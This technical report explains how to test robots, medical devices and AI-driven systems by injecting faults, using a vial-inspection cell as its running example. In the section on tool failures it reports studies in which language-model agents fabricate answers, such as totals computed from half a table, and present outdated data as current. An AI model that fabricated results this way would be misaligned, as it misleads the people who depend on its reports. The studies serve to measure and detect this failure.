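Testers should cut the power at several points in the arm's cycle, including while it holds a rejected vial, because the effect depends on when the power fails. Brakes that close without power keep the arm from falling, but a gripper that needs compressed air may open. If the cell loses the record of a vial's verdict, it must not count that vial as accepted after the restart. Testers should test a brief dip in power separately, since the camera may restart while the computer keeps running.

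### Detecting enough faults in time

Engineers express how much a system detects as its diagnostic coverage:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures that the system detects / rate of all dangerous failures.

Suppose the arm has ten dangerous failures per million hours, eight from a slipping gripper and two from a worn brake. If the cell detects every slip but no brake wear, its coverage is 80%, although it misses one of the two faults. ISO 13849, the standard behind the robot performance levels, rates coverage of 60% to under 90% as low, 90% to under 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. To show 99% coverage at 95% confidence, testers must inject 299 faults, chosen in proportion to how often each occurs, and the cell must detect all of them.

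The cell also has to detect a fault before the fault causes harm. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the time from a fault to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervenes. A system must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval.

Suppose a fault occurs while the arm is moving at 1 m/s. The cell takes 100 ms to detect it, and the brakes then slow the arm evenly to a stop in 200 ms. Before braking, the arm travels 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m. During braking its average speed is 0.5 m/s, so it travels another 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 m and stops after 0.2 m in total. If a rack of vials stands 0.15 m away, the cell must detect the fault within 50 ms or move the arm more slowly.

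Doubling the arm's speed from 1 m/s to 2 m/s triples its stopping distance in this example, from 0.2 m to 0.6 m. At 2 m/s, the arm travels 0.2 m before braking starts and another 0.4 m during the 400 ms the brakes need to stop it at 5 m/s². The fault may also speed the arm up. If the arm starts at 1 m/s and accelerates at 5 m/s² until the cell detects the fault, it stops after 0.35 m instead of 0.2 m. Testers should therefore measure the stopping distance with the fault present, at the highest speed and load.

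Mild faults can take longer to detect than severe ones. Suppose the cell compares the arm's measured position with its commanded position and stops when they differ by 20 mm. If the arm jams when it should be moving at 1 m/s, the difference reaches 20 mm after 20 ms. If a weak motor moves the arm 5% too slowly, the difference takes 400 ms to reach 20 mm. A biased position sensor never triggers the stop, because the controller moves the arm until the wrong reading matches the target. Detecting that fault requires an independent check, such as having the arm touch a fixed mark.

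The detector has a different time limit when a fault affects the product. A scale that reads too high could lead the cell to accept an underfilled vial within seconds. But if the plant holds each vial for an hour before sending it on, which means holding about 417 vials at a time, the detector has up to an hour to raise the alarm.

### Where to inject the fault

Testers can inject the same fault at four levels.

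| Level | How testers imitate a stuck sensor | What the test can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Overwrite the value inside the program | Whether the program handles that value | Whether a real fault produces that value |
| Simulation | Freeze the sensor in a simulated cell | What the arm would hit, over thousands of runs | Effects that nobody put into the simulator |
| Real controller, simulated body | Send a frozen signal to the real controller | Real timing and computing limits | Real friction, force and wear |
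| Real machine | Freeze the sensor's signal on the working cell | How the whole cell responds | Many repetitions, or faults too dangerous to cause |

The third level is usually called hardware-in-the-loop testing. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends measuring the accuracy and delay of the equipment that connects the real device to the simulated patient. Without these measurements, a device that reacts in time could fail the test because the equipment added, say, 50 ms, or testers could attribute the device's own delay to the equipment. A plant can run most of its tests in simulation and repeat a sample on the real cell to check that the results agree.

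Choosing faults at random can waste most of the tests. A brief error in the steering command, for example, may do nothing on an empty road but cause a crash beside another car. *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents DriveFI, a tool that injects faults into driving software and predicts which fault at which moment would endanger the car. In tests on software from NVIDIA and Baidu, DriveFI found 561 safety-critical faults in under four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. The 561 faults are little help in estimating how often a car would crash, because the tool searched for the worst cases.

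### Flipped bits and silent errors

A computer stores each of a model's parameters as a row of bits. A fault can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back, and the effect depends heavily on which bit flips. The table shows how bit flips change 0.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.0 |
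| Last bit of the fraction | About 0.504 |

A range check would catch the enormous value but not the others. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits, but it does not help when the processor miscalculates and stores the wrong result intact. Engineers call this silent data corruption if the processor gives no error message.

In 2021, Dixit and colleagues at Facebook reported in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* that they had traced missing files to one processor core that made certain calculations wrongly. For example, it gave 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, when the correct answer is 156. The same year, Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores That Don't Count* that they found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions in a 54-day training period to silent data corruption.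 These figures don't include corruption that went unnoticed.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent data corruption. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but some models still ended up with different parameters, and in some runs the training loss suddenly jumped. For a static model such as the cell's, the main risk is instead a wrong verdict during use.

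Checksums can catch many arithmetic errors in a neural network, which consists largely of matrix multiplications. If C = A × B, then adding up the rows of C must give the same result as adding up the rows of A and multiplying the sum by B. Suppose the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B is a column containing 5 and 6. The correct results are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The rows of A add up to (4, 6), and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If the processor returns 38 instead of 39, the results add up to 55, which reveals the error. In practice the check needs a tolerance for rounding, so it misses very small errors.

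To find out how flipped bits affect the cell, testers can flip bits in a copy of the model and rerun stored photographs. They can't try every bit, since a model with 10 million 16-bit parameters has 160 million of them. If 299 random flips change no verdict, the testers can conclude that fewer than 1% of flips do, but that could still be nearly 1.6 million bits. Sign and exponent bits are worth testing separately because flipping them tends to do the most damage.

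### When a learned controller keeps moving

Faults are harder to notice in robots run by vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. Conventional control software often stops with an error when a value is missing or out of range, but a neural network produces an action from almost any image, even an outdated one.

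*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, π0.5 and GR00T, on simulated tasks from the LIBERO collection. The robot had one camera overlooking the scene and one on its wrist. The researchers made one camera send either black images or the same old image repeatedly. These are the results for π0.5 when the wrist camera failed at the start of the task.

| Share of runs | Normal | Black image | Frozen image |
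|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Robot moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Contact force stayed above 100 N for at least five steps | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

Both faults ruin the task, but the frozen image is much more dangerous. During the first 20 steps, about one second, the commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with a working camera. By steps 50 to 79, their direction was almost unrelated to the correct one. A detector that monitored only the commands would therefore have had little evidence of the fault during the first second. The cell's arm in the stopping example has only a tenth of that time.

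Testers also need to vary when the fault begins. When the wrist image froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still completed 69.3% of the tasks. Black images caused slightly more dropped objects than frozen ones at that stage, but the difference could be due to chance. With a black wrist image, versions of the models trained without readings of the arm's own joints dropped the object in 28.7% and 42.7% of runs, compared with 4.0% and 6.7% for the versions that had those readings.

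The researchers repeated part of the experiment on a real robot, using π0.5 to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. The robot succeeded every time with working cameras, nine times with a black scene image and five times with a frozen one. It failed every time when the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the robot touched something it shouldn't have, which a count of completed tasks would have missed. With only ten trials, even ten successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. In simulation, π0.5 had completed only 23.3% of tasks with a black scene image. The robots and tasks were different, but the gap is still a good reason not to use simulated success rates to predict how a real robot will perform.

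Suh and colleagues also tried two remedies: training with black images and replacing the faulty image data inside the model. Both raised the success rate in some conditions but could also increase unwanted contact. A plant that adds such a remedy should measure both safety and the success rate again.

### Does robustness carry over from one fault to another?

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), one of several harder versions of the LIBERO tasks, changes seven conditions, some of which resemble physical faults. For example, it shifts the camera's position and angle at random (*Libra-VLA*, 2026), much as a loose bracket might. The model OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.6% of the tasks overall, but 56.4% when the camera had moved and 31.9% when the arm started in a different position.

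A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% overall and 96.2% with a changed starting position, but only 60.9% with a moved camera, about 15 points below the best competing model. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 88.1% under sensor noise, the best of the models compared, but completed only 9.8% of tasks with a moved camera. Newer models are more robust overall, but a high average does not show that a model will still work when a loose bracket shifts its camera.

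*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) focuses on hardware setup errors. It compares OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained further on the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. The extra training raised success from 70.1% to 86.7% with a tilted camera and from 59.0% to 78.7% with a displaced one. On every other fault, the two versions' success rates were within two percentage points. One of these faults rotated the arm's coordinate system, so the model's "forward" differed slightly from the arm's. A rotation of 3° would put the arm about 26 mm off course after half a metre.

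Under the same calibration faults, the share of tasks completed by another model, X-VLA, fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 96.8%. X-VLA outputs the position the arm should reach, whereas the others output the next small movement. It probably did better because an arm with a fixed target can keep correcting its position, while errors in small movements can add up. A plant can ask its supplier which kind of command the controller gives.

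Noise in the joint readings had almost no effect in *LIBERO-RIG*, where the success rate was 93.1% with noise and 93.2% without. But the testers added noise only to the readings sent to the model. The low-level controller, which carries out the commands, still received the true values. In a real robot, a faulty joint sensor may send bad readings to both. The robots' cameras were also working, and Suh's experiment suggests that joint readings matter much more when a camera has failed. Testers should therefore inject joint faults at the sensor and repeat the tests with a camera fault present.

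### Locked and stiff joints

In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm with seven joints and locked one joint, limited how far it could turn or increased its friction. The π0.5 model completed 96.6% of tasks with a healthy arm. With one joint locked, it completed 48.4% on average, ranging from 0% when the second joint from the base was locked to 86.9% when the sixth was. Locking only the sixth joint would therefore have greatly understated how much a locked joint can reduce performance.

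Some tasks are physically impossible with a locked joint, so the model isn't responsible for every failure. Friction is a better test of the model because the arm can still reach every position. With friction in one joint at 150 times its normal setting, average success was 61.4%, but it was 9.6% when the fourth joint was affected. The model's commands moved the arm differently than they had in training, and each new error put the arm in a position less like those in training.

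The researchers also locked a joint temporarily, then released it and let the model continue with a healthy arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the model completed the task. Even a brief jam can cause the model to fail after the joint is released, so testing should continue after the part starts working again.

Two existing remedies did not help. A model trained to withstand noisy commands completed 47.5% of tasks with a locked joint, slightly fewer than the original. A method that recalculates the arm's movement around the locked joint completed 46.8%, even though the researchers specified which joint had failed. Their own method estimates the fault from recent joint movements and adjusts the commands. It raised success to 55.2% with a locked joint. It also raised success from 61.4% to 66.6% with high friction, although they had trained it only on locked joints.

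These figures count completed tasks, which is the wrong measure for many plants. In the vial cell, for example, the arm should stop if a joint locks. A controller that compensates for a stiff joint may keep the line running while the joint gets worse, until it can no longer compensate. The plant should also limit how long the cell may run while compensating for a fault before it raises an alarm.

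### Closed-loop medical devices

The same masking can occur in a closed-loop medical device, which measures something about a patient and adjusts the treatment automatically. Insulin systems that respond to blood glucose are one example. FDA warns that such a device can keep a reading stable while the patient gets worse, so the alarm on the patient monitor never sounds. A device that controls blood pressure may keep the pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug to a patient who is bleeding. FDA recommends displaying current and past doses, and telling the user when the device has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected.

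The 2023 guidance is final but not binding. It asks makers to include these hazards, among others, in their risk analysis:

| Part of the device | Faults to consider |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Noise, poor accuracy, calibration that drifts |
| Pump or other actuator | Failure, or a delivered amount that differs from the commanded one |
| Connections between parts | Lost communication, delays |
| Whole device | "Any single fault in the system" and possible interactions between faults |

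Before sale, makers should show that the device responds as intended to foreseeable disturbances, including sensor noise, loss of sensor signal and actuator failure. FDA recommends stress-testing the finished device under clinically relevant worst-case conditions. Makers can use simulated patients for some of the evidence, but they should compare the simulation with data they did not use to build it.

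The device also needs fallback modes for the faults it detects. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device can warn the user and continue at a predetermined dose. Stopping, as a robot does in an emergency, may not be safe, because interrupting an anaesthetic or a ventilator can harm the patient. The maker has to allow for the user's reaction time and test whether users can take over.

Limits on the dose give some protection even against a fault that nobody detects. FDA suggests limiting the dose rate, how fast that rate changes and the total dose, including the part that has not yet taken effect. For example, an oxygen and anaesthetic system should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, whatever its algorithm calculates. Such a limit is particularly useful with a neural network because testers can check it without understanding the network. FDA's guidance gives no specific recommendations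 on machine learning, and the agency advises makers who use machine learning to discuss their design and test plan with it. The guidance also sets no general time limit for detecting a fault.

### Surgical robots

*CDRH New* (2026), a list of updates from FDA's medical device centre, records a draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes 50 pages of recommendations for marketing submissions, including criteria for system stability, delay, and the motion and position control of instruments. As in the arm example, delay matters because of how far the instrument can move in that time. At 50 mm/s it travels 10 mm in 200 ms, which is a long way inside a patient.

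The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*. It excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although FDA states that some of the recommendations may be relevant to them. This is a large gap for fault testing because an autonomous robot has to detect a lagging instrument itself, without a surgeon at the console who may notice the lag and stop.

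Industry and patient groups asked FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements and align it with other guidance, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The groups also raised questions about animal testing and simulation. The answer on simulation will be especially important for physical faults, because testers can't deliberately jam an instrument inside a patient.

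FDA took up the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December. The aim was to learn from users, makers and others how to evaluate the robots' benefits and risks (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026). RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* reports that the agency has authorised more than 50 robotic systems. FDA also plans to prioritise guidance on surgical robots in fiscal 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Until FDA issues guidance for autonomous robots, their makers could use much of the closed-loop fault list, since these robots also have sensors, a control algorithm and actuators that can fail.

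## How is the failure of a dependency tested?

A cell whose camera, scale and arm all work can still release a bad vial if an outside service fails. To test for this, engineers cut off, delay or falsify what the service sends and measure how the cell responds. Suppose the cell depends on five services: the plant network, the product database, a time server, a server that stores the verdicts, and a cloud service that uses another company's model to read the lot number on each label. A service can fail in six ways. The examples are invented.

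| Failure | Example | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The database is down | The request times out |
| Late answer | A lot number arrives when the next vial is already in place | The reply misses its deadline |
| Partial answer | The database sends three of five settings | Two settings are absent, if the cell knows to expect five |
| Wrong but well-formed answer | The reader returns lot 4871 instead of 4817 | None |
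| Outdated answer | The database sends yesterday's settings | None, unless the settings carry a date |
| Unannounced change | The supplier replaces its model, and the new one confuses 1 and 7 more often | None in any single answer |

The last three are the hardest to detect because every answer arrives on time and in the right format. After an unannounced change, most answers may still be correct, so testers can detect the change only by comparing many answers.

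### Mapping the dependencies

Testers start with a dependency map that lists every outside service, what the cell needs it for, how long the cell can work without it, and what the service itself depends on. Recording the cell's network traffic for a few weeks can reveal services the designers forgot, although it would miss a licence check that runs once a year.

The map also allows a rough estimate of how often the cell will lack something it needs. If each of the five services is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five are available

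0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%

of the time. The remaining 0.5% is about 44 hours a year, during which about 18,000 vials would reach the cell.

If all five services run on one power supply and fail only when it does, the cell is without at least one service for about nine hours a year instead of 44, but it loses all five at once.

An estimate of how often a service and its backup will both be down is too optimistic if it ignores causes they share. Suppose the plant adds a second label reader that is also available 99.9% of the time. If the two fail independently, both are down for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each reader's downtime comes from the same network outages, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, 100 times as long. Testers should therefore trace the dependencies of both services until they know whether they share a cable, a data centre or a supplier.

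Availability figures also count only whether a service answers. A database that sends yesterday's settings all day is available 100% of the time.

### Stand-in services that fail on command

A stand-in service is a program that takes the place of the real one and can fail in any of the six ways. Testers use it in five steps:

1. They run the cell with the real service and record every answer.
2. They replay the recorded answers and check that the cell's verdicts stay the same.
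3. They replay them again with one answer removed, delayed or altered.
4. They find the first point at which the cell behaves differently.
5. After a repair, they repeat exactly the same failure.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a testing tool for language-model agents, which complete tasks by calling outside tools such as databases and search services. The testing tool replays a recorded run with one answer changed, so testers can attribute any difference in the agent's behavior to that change. But once the agent makes different calls, the recording has no answers for them, and the testing tool has to call the real services.

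The test plan must state how long the failure lasts, because a second attempt may succeed if the failure is short. It must also state how long the dependency's answer is delayed. At 10,000 vials a day, a vial reaches the cell every 8.6 seconds. If the cell waits three seconds for an answer and tries three times, one vial can take nine seconds, and a queue forms. A ten-second delay also tests whether the cell attaches the late lot number to the wrong vial.

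Testers should also confirm that the system encountered the failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) made one tool unavailable in each of 384 trials, but in 29% of them the agent never called that tool. Counting those trials as successes would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

### What agents do when their tools fail

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that used real files, small databases and a local web server. They caused nine kinds of failure in 2,100 runs and compared each final answer with the correct one. They counted an answer as fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values. The table gives four of the nine kinds.

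| Failure | Correct | Fabricated | Reported a problem or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. An agent can mistake half a table for a complete one, whereas a refusal gives it no data to misuse. The 38.3% may be too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's output couldn't be cut short, so it stayed the same.

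The agents also fabricated answers at different rates, DeepSeek-V4 in 5.5% of all runs with a failure and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. In runs with a partial answer, though, DeepSeek-V4's rate was 27.2%.

Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% overstates how well they can tell wrong values from correct ones. Mazumder and Lia found a similar gap. Their five agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed openly, and 48% of those in which it returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. When a tool gave India's population from the 2011 census, three of the five agents presented it as current, although the tool's answer included the year.

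None of these three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. The gap between open and hidden failures is more likely to hold for those models than the rates are, because it appeared in all three studies, which used different tasks and models.

The usual remedies fix only some failures. For the weakest agent that Mazumder and Lia tested, retrying raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Its pass rate on outdated data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 whatever they tried, because asking again returns the same old value. Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, but detection of wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed fewer failures than ordinary models from the same families and recovered about as often.

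Frequent failures can lower an agent's performance even when they are reported openly. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) reports that rejecting 10% of tool calls at random noticeably lowered performance at every level of difficulty. At that rate, an agent that makes seven calls has a 48% chance that none will be rejected. The model itself can also be the dependency that fails. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment in which faults injected into the connection between the agent and its model cut success rates by up to 50 percentage points.

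Agents' results also vary when nothing fails, so testers need repeated fault-free runs to measure the effect of a failure. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With timeouts, 59.6% of runs matched a fault-free run, which is within ordinary variation. Without the 63.3% baseline, a tester could wrongly attribute all the mismatches to the timeouts.

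### Checking the form and age of an answer

Ordinary code can catch many bad answers before a model uses them. It can check that every expected field is present, has the right type and unit, and lies within a plausible range. For the cell, it should also check that the product named in the settings is the one on the line.

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that combines such checks with a second language model. Its code checks that the answer's main values appear in what the tools returned and recalculates totals. With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version used only a language model to judge whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

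Recalculation can't catch the revenue error, however, because half the rows do add up to $32,000. The check also requires the expected number of rows, which the database has to supply separately.

An age check compares the date of the data with the current time. It must use the time when somebody last confirmed the settings, because a server can send an old copy with today's date on the reply. The check also depends on the time server, so testers should run it with that server's clock set wrong.

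An age limit alone may not be enough. If the plant changes products every 12 hours, an hour-old copy of the settings will be wrong one time in twelve. Comparing the product name with the batch order catches that error however old the copy is. To test these checks, the stand-in service sends old settings with a new date, settings for another product, and a complete set with one value slightly wrong. The last will probably pass the checks, which would show that the plant needs an independent source for that value.

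### Chaos engineering and its limits in a plant

Stand-in services imitate only the failures that testers thought of. Chaos engineering goes further by causing failures in the live system, to find weaknesses before customers do. Netflix popularised it with a program that shut down the company's own servers at random during working hours. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, predict that it will stay within set limits during a failure, and then cause that failure for a small share of users. They stop the experiment if the measure goes outside those limits. The experiment can reveal a dependency that is missing from the map.

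A drug plant can't directly copy a streaming service's method of causing random failures, because a patient can't undo an injection the way a viewer can restart a film. Random failures also conflict with the scripted, approved test that the draft Annex 22 expects, and disconnecting a shared database might stop other production lines.

The plant can instead schedule the experiment during maintenance, run water-filled vials that it will destroy, and disconnect the real services one at a time. This tests the real network and software, but not under normal load, and staff who expect a failure at ten o'clock will respond faster than a night shift that isn't expecting one.

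### Fixed reference inputs

The plant can detect an unannounced change in another company's model by sending it the same inputs at regular intervals and comparing the answers with stored ones. If the plant uses 299 photographs of labels, a change that alters 1% of readings has a 95% chance of altering at least one of the 299. Worn and smudged labels are good choices because a small change is most likely to affect a reading that was already uncertain. If the model returns confidence scores, comparing them can reveal a change before any reading differs.

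Exact comparison works only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. If the outputs vary, the plant has to run each input several times and compare error rates.

The interval between runs determines how much product is at risk. With one run a day, up to 10,000 vials can pass between a change and its discovery, unless the plant holds them until the next run. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of updates reduces the risk, but the plant uses reference inputs to check that the supplier follows the contract. Retesting after an announced update is a separate task.

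### When the model is the same but the computer is not

A fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour, because the software and hardware that run the model also affect the result. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Splitting a model across two processors changes the order of millions of additions. This changes the model's answer only if two possible answers were nearly tied.

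Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, measured how often that happens. They ran a medical language model in a standard setup, then on two processors with software called DeepSpeed, keeping the parameters, questions and settings the same. The output differed on 12,409 of 48,622 questions in one collection (25.5%) and on 7,517 of 16,407 in another (45.8%). Some differences may be harmless changes of wording. A plant that repeats the comparison should also run the original setup twice, to see how much the outputs vary between identical runs.

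The researchers also searched for slightly altered images that a model judged correctly in the standard setup but wrongly in the new one. They succeeded for 21% to 43% of images with models that only classify images, and for 32% to 98% with models that also read text. Because these figures come from a deliberate search, they don't predict how often such images would occur in a hospital. Running a few sensitive parts of the model at higher precision lowered the search's average success rate from 56% to 21%, but for one combination of model and software the rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

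Test results therefore apply to the combination of a model and the system that runs it. Before release, the plant should run its challenge cases on the production computers. It should also ask any cloud supplier to report changes to hardware and execution software, as well as new model versions.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped before an intersection with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

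The following Tuesday, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the outage also caused a spike in requests that created a backlog, and some cars waited for an answer in already congested traffic. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

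During the outage, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then announced a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively, and said it would revise its emergency procedures.

By this account, the cars could handle a dark signal, and the failed dependency was the service that confirmed their decisions. It responded late because one cause had led many cars to send requests at once. In an invented example, a support centre can answer 40 requests a minute and normally gets ten. If an outage raises that to 100, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. A test with one car at one dark signal would not reveal this delay.

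Waymo's account is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible. It also omits how many cars stalled and how long they waited, so the 7,000 crossings can't be turned into a failure rate. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Such proof would have to include testing the confirmation service with requests from the whole fleet.

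### Medical devices built on another company's model

A growing number of medical products could have this kind of dependency at their core, because their makers build them on another company's general-purpose model. On 18 August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance and sets no requirements.

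In FDA's view, the device maker must evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it. The maker may know little about that model or when it will change. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA asks how makers can detect and respond to these changes, for example through contracts and technical controls. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options for controlling changes, ranging from a record in the maker's own quality system to FDA's approval before the change takes effect.

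FDA also proposes a voluntary, confidential master file. The model's developer would send information directly to the agency, and a device maker with permission could refer to that information without seeing it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker, who can tell FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known failure modes, results for subgroups and commitments about updates. Having a file would not mean that FDA had approved the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

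FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks FDA to raise requirements gradually with risk, develop evaluation standards with industry, and test specific tasks instead of a general "competency". Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies held responsible for the devices' safety and performance because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the regulatory consultant Adrienne Lenz (2026) objects that FDA's paper never explains how a maker should derive acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary, a question she thinks should come first.

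The master file would help FDA's reviewers more than the device maker, who couldn't read it and would still need reference inputs to notice a change in the model. Submitting one is also voluntary, and a developer that earns little from medical devices may not bother. The update commitments could be the most useful part, because only the developer knows in advance that the model will change. A small device maker may lack the bargaining power to get such a commitment by contract, so FDA could help more by making advance notice a condition of using the file.

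## Does the fallback work when failures come together?

Testing one failure at a time doesn't show what happens when failures happen together, or when the fallback needs the part that has just failed. Suppose the cell handles a poor photograph by showing it to a person on a screen. If the photograph is poor because a lamp is failing, the person has to judge the same dim picture.

### When is each fallback safe?

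| Fallback | Safe when | Unsafe example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still harms nobody | A car stops on a railway crossing |
| Slow down | The danger falls with speed and the system can still sense enough | A car crawls in the fast lane of a motorway |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The task has to continue and the simpler controller's sensors work | The backup steers by the camera that has failed |
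| Abstain | The case can wait until somebody decides | A ventilator gives no setting for the next breath |
| Hand over | A person has the time, information and practice to act | A driver gets half a second's warning |

The safe fallback depends on the situation and can change from one moment to the next. A car whose camera fails on a railway crossing should clear the crossing before it stops. In the San Francisco power cut, some taxis stopped in the middle of intersections. FDA notes that a safeguard for a closed-loop medical device may suit some patient groups or settings but not others. Testers should therefore trigger the fallback in the worst situations they can find as well as in ordinary ones.

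They also have to test the whole course of the fallback, from entry to restart.

| Stage | Challenge in the vial cell | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Trigger a stop while the arm holds a rejected vial | The vial never reaches the accepted ones |
| Stable operation | Keep the fallback running for a whole shift | No growing backlog |
| Recovery | Remove the fault and restart | No old verdict or setting carries over to a new vial |
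| Repeated switching | Hold the lamp at the brightness that triggers the stop | The cell stops once and stays stopped |
| Failure of the fallback | Let nobody answer the alarm | The cell stays stopped and calls someone else |

Sending every vial to a person would require seven inspectors, because about 417 vials arrive each hour and one person can inspect 60. The cell also needs separate thresholds for stopping and restarting, so that it doesn't switch repeatedly. For example, it could stop below 80% brightness and restart only above 90%.

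A fallback can also break without anyone noticing, because it is rarely used. If a backup fails about once every ten years and the plant checks it once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the backup is broken about 5% of the time. Monthly checks reduce this to about 0.4%.

### A simple controller behind a learned one

When a machine has to keep moving, engineers can back up a learned controller with a simpler one whose safety they can verify. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine. This controller may be a neural network. A monitor switches control between it and the backup. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and they have to design the switching rule for each system.

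The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose the cell's arm moves towards a rack at a steady 1 m/s and needs 0.1 m to brake, as in the earlier stopping example. If the monitor checks every 20 ms, the arm may travel another 0.02 m between checks, so the monitor has to switch when the rack is 0.12 m away.

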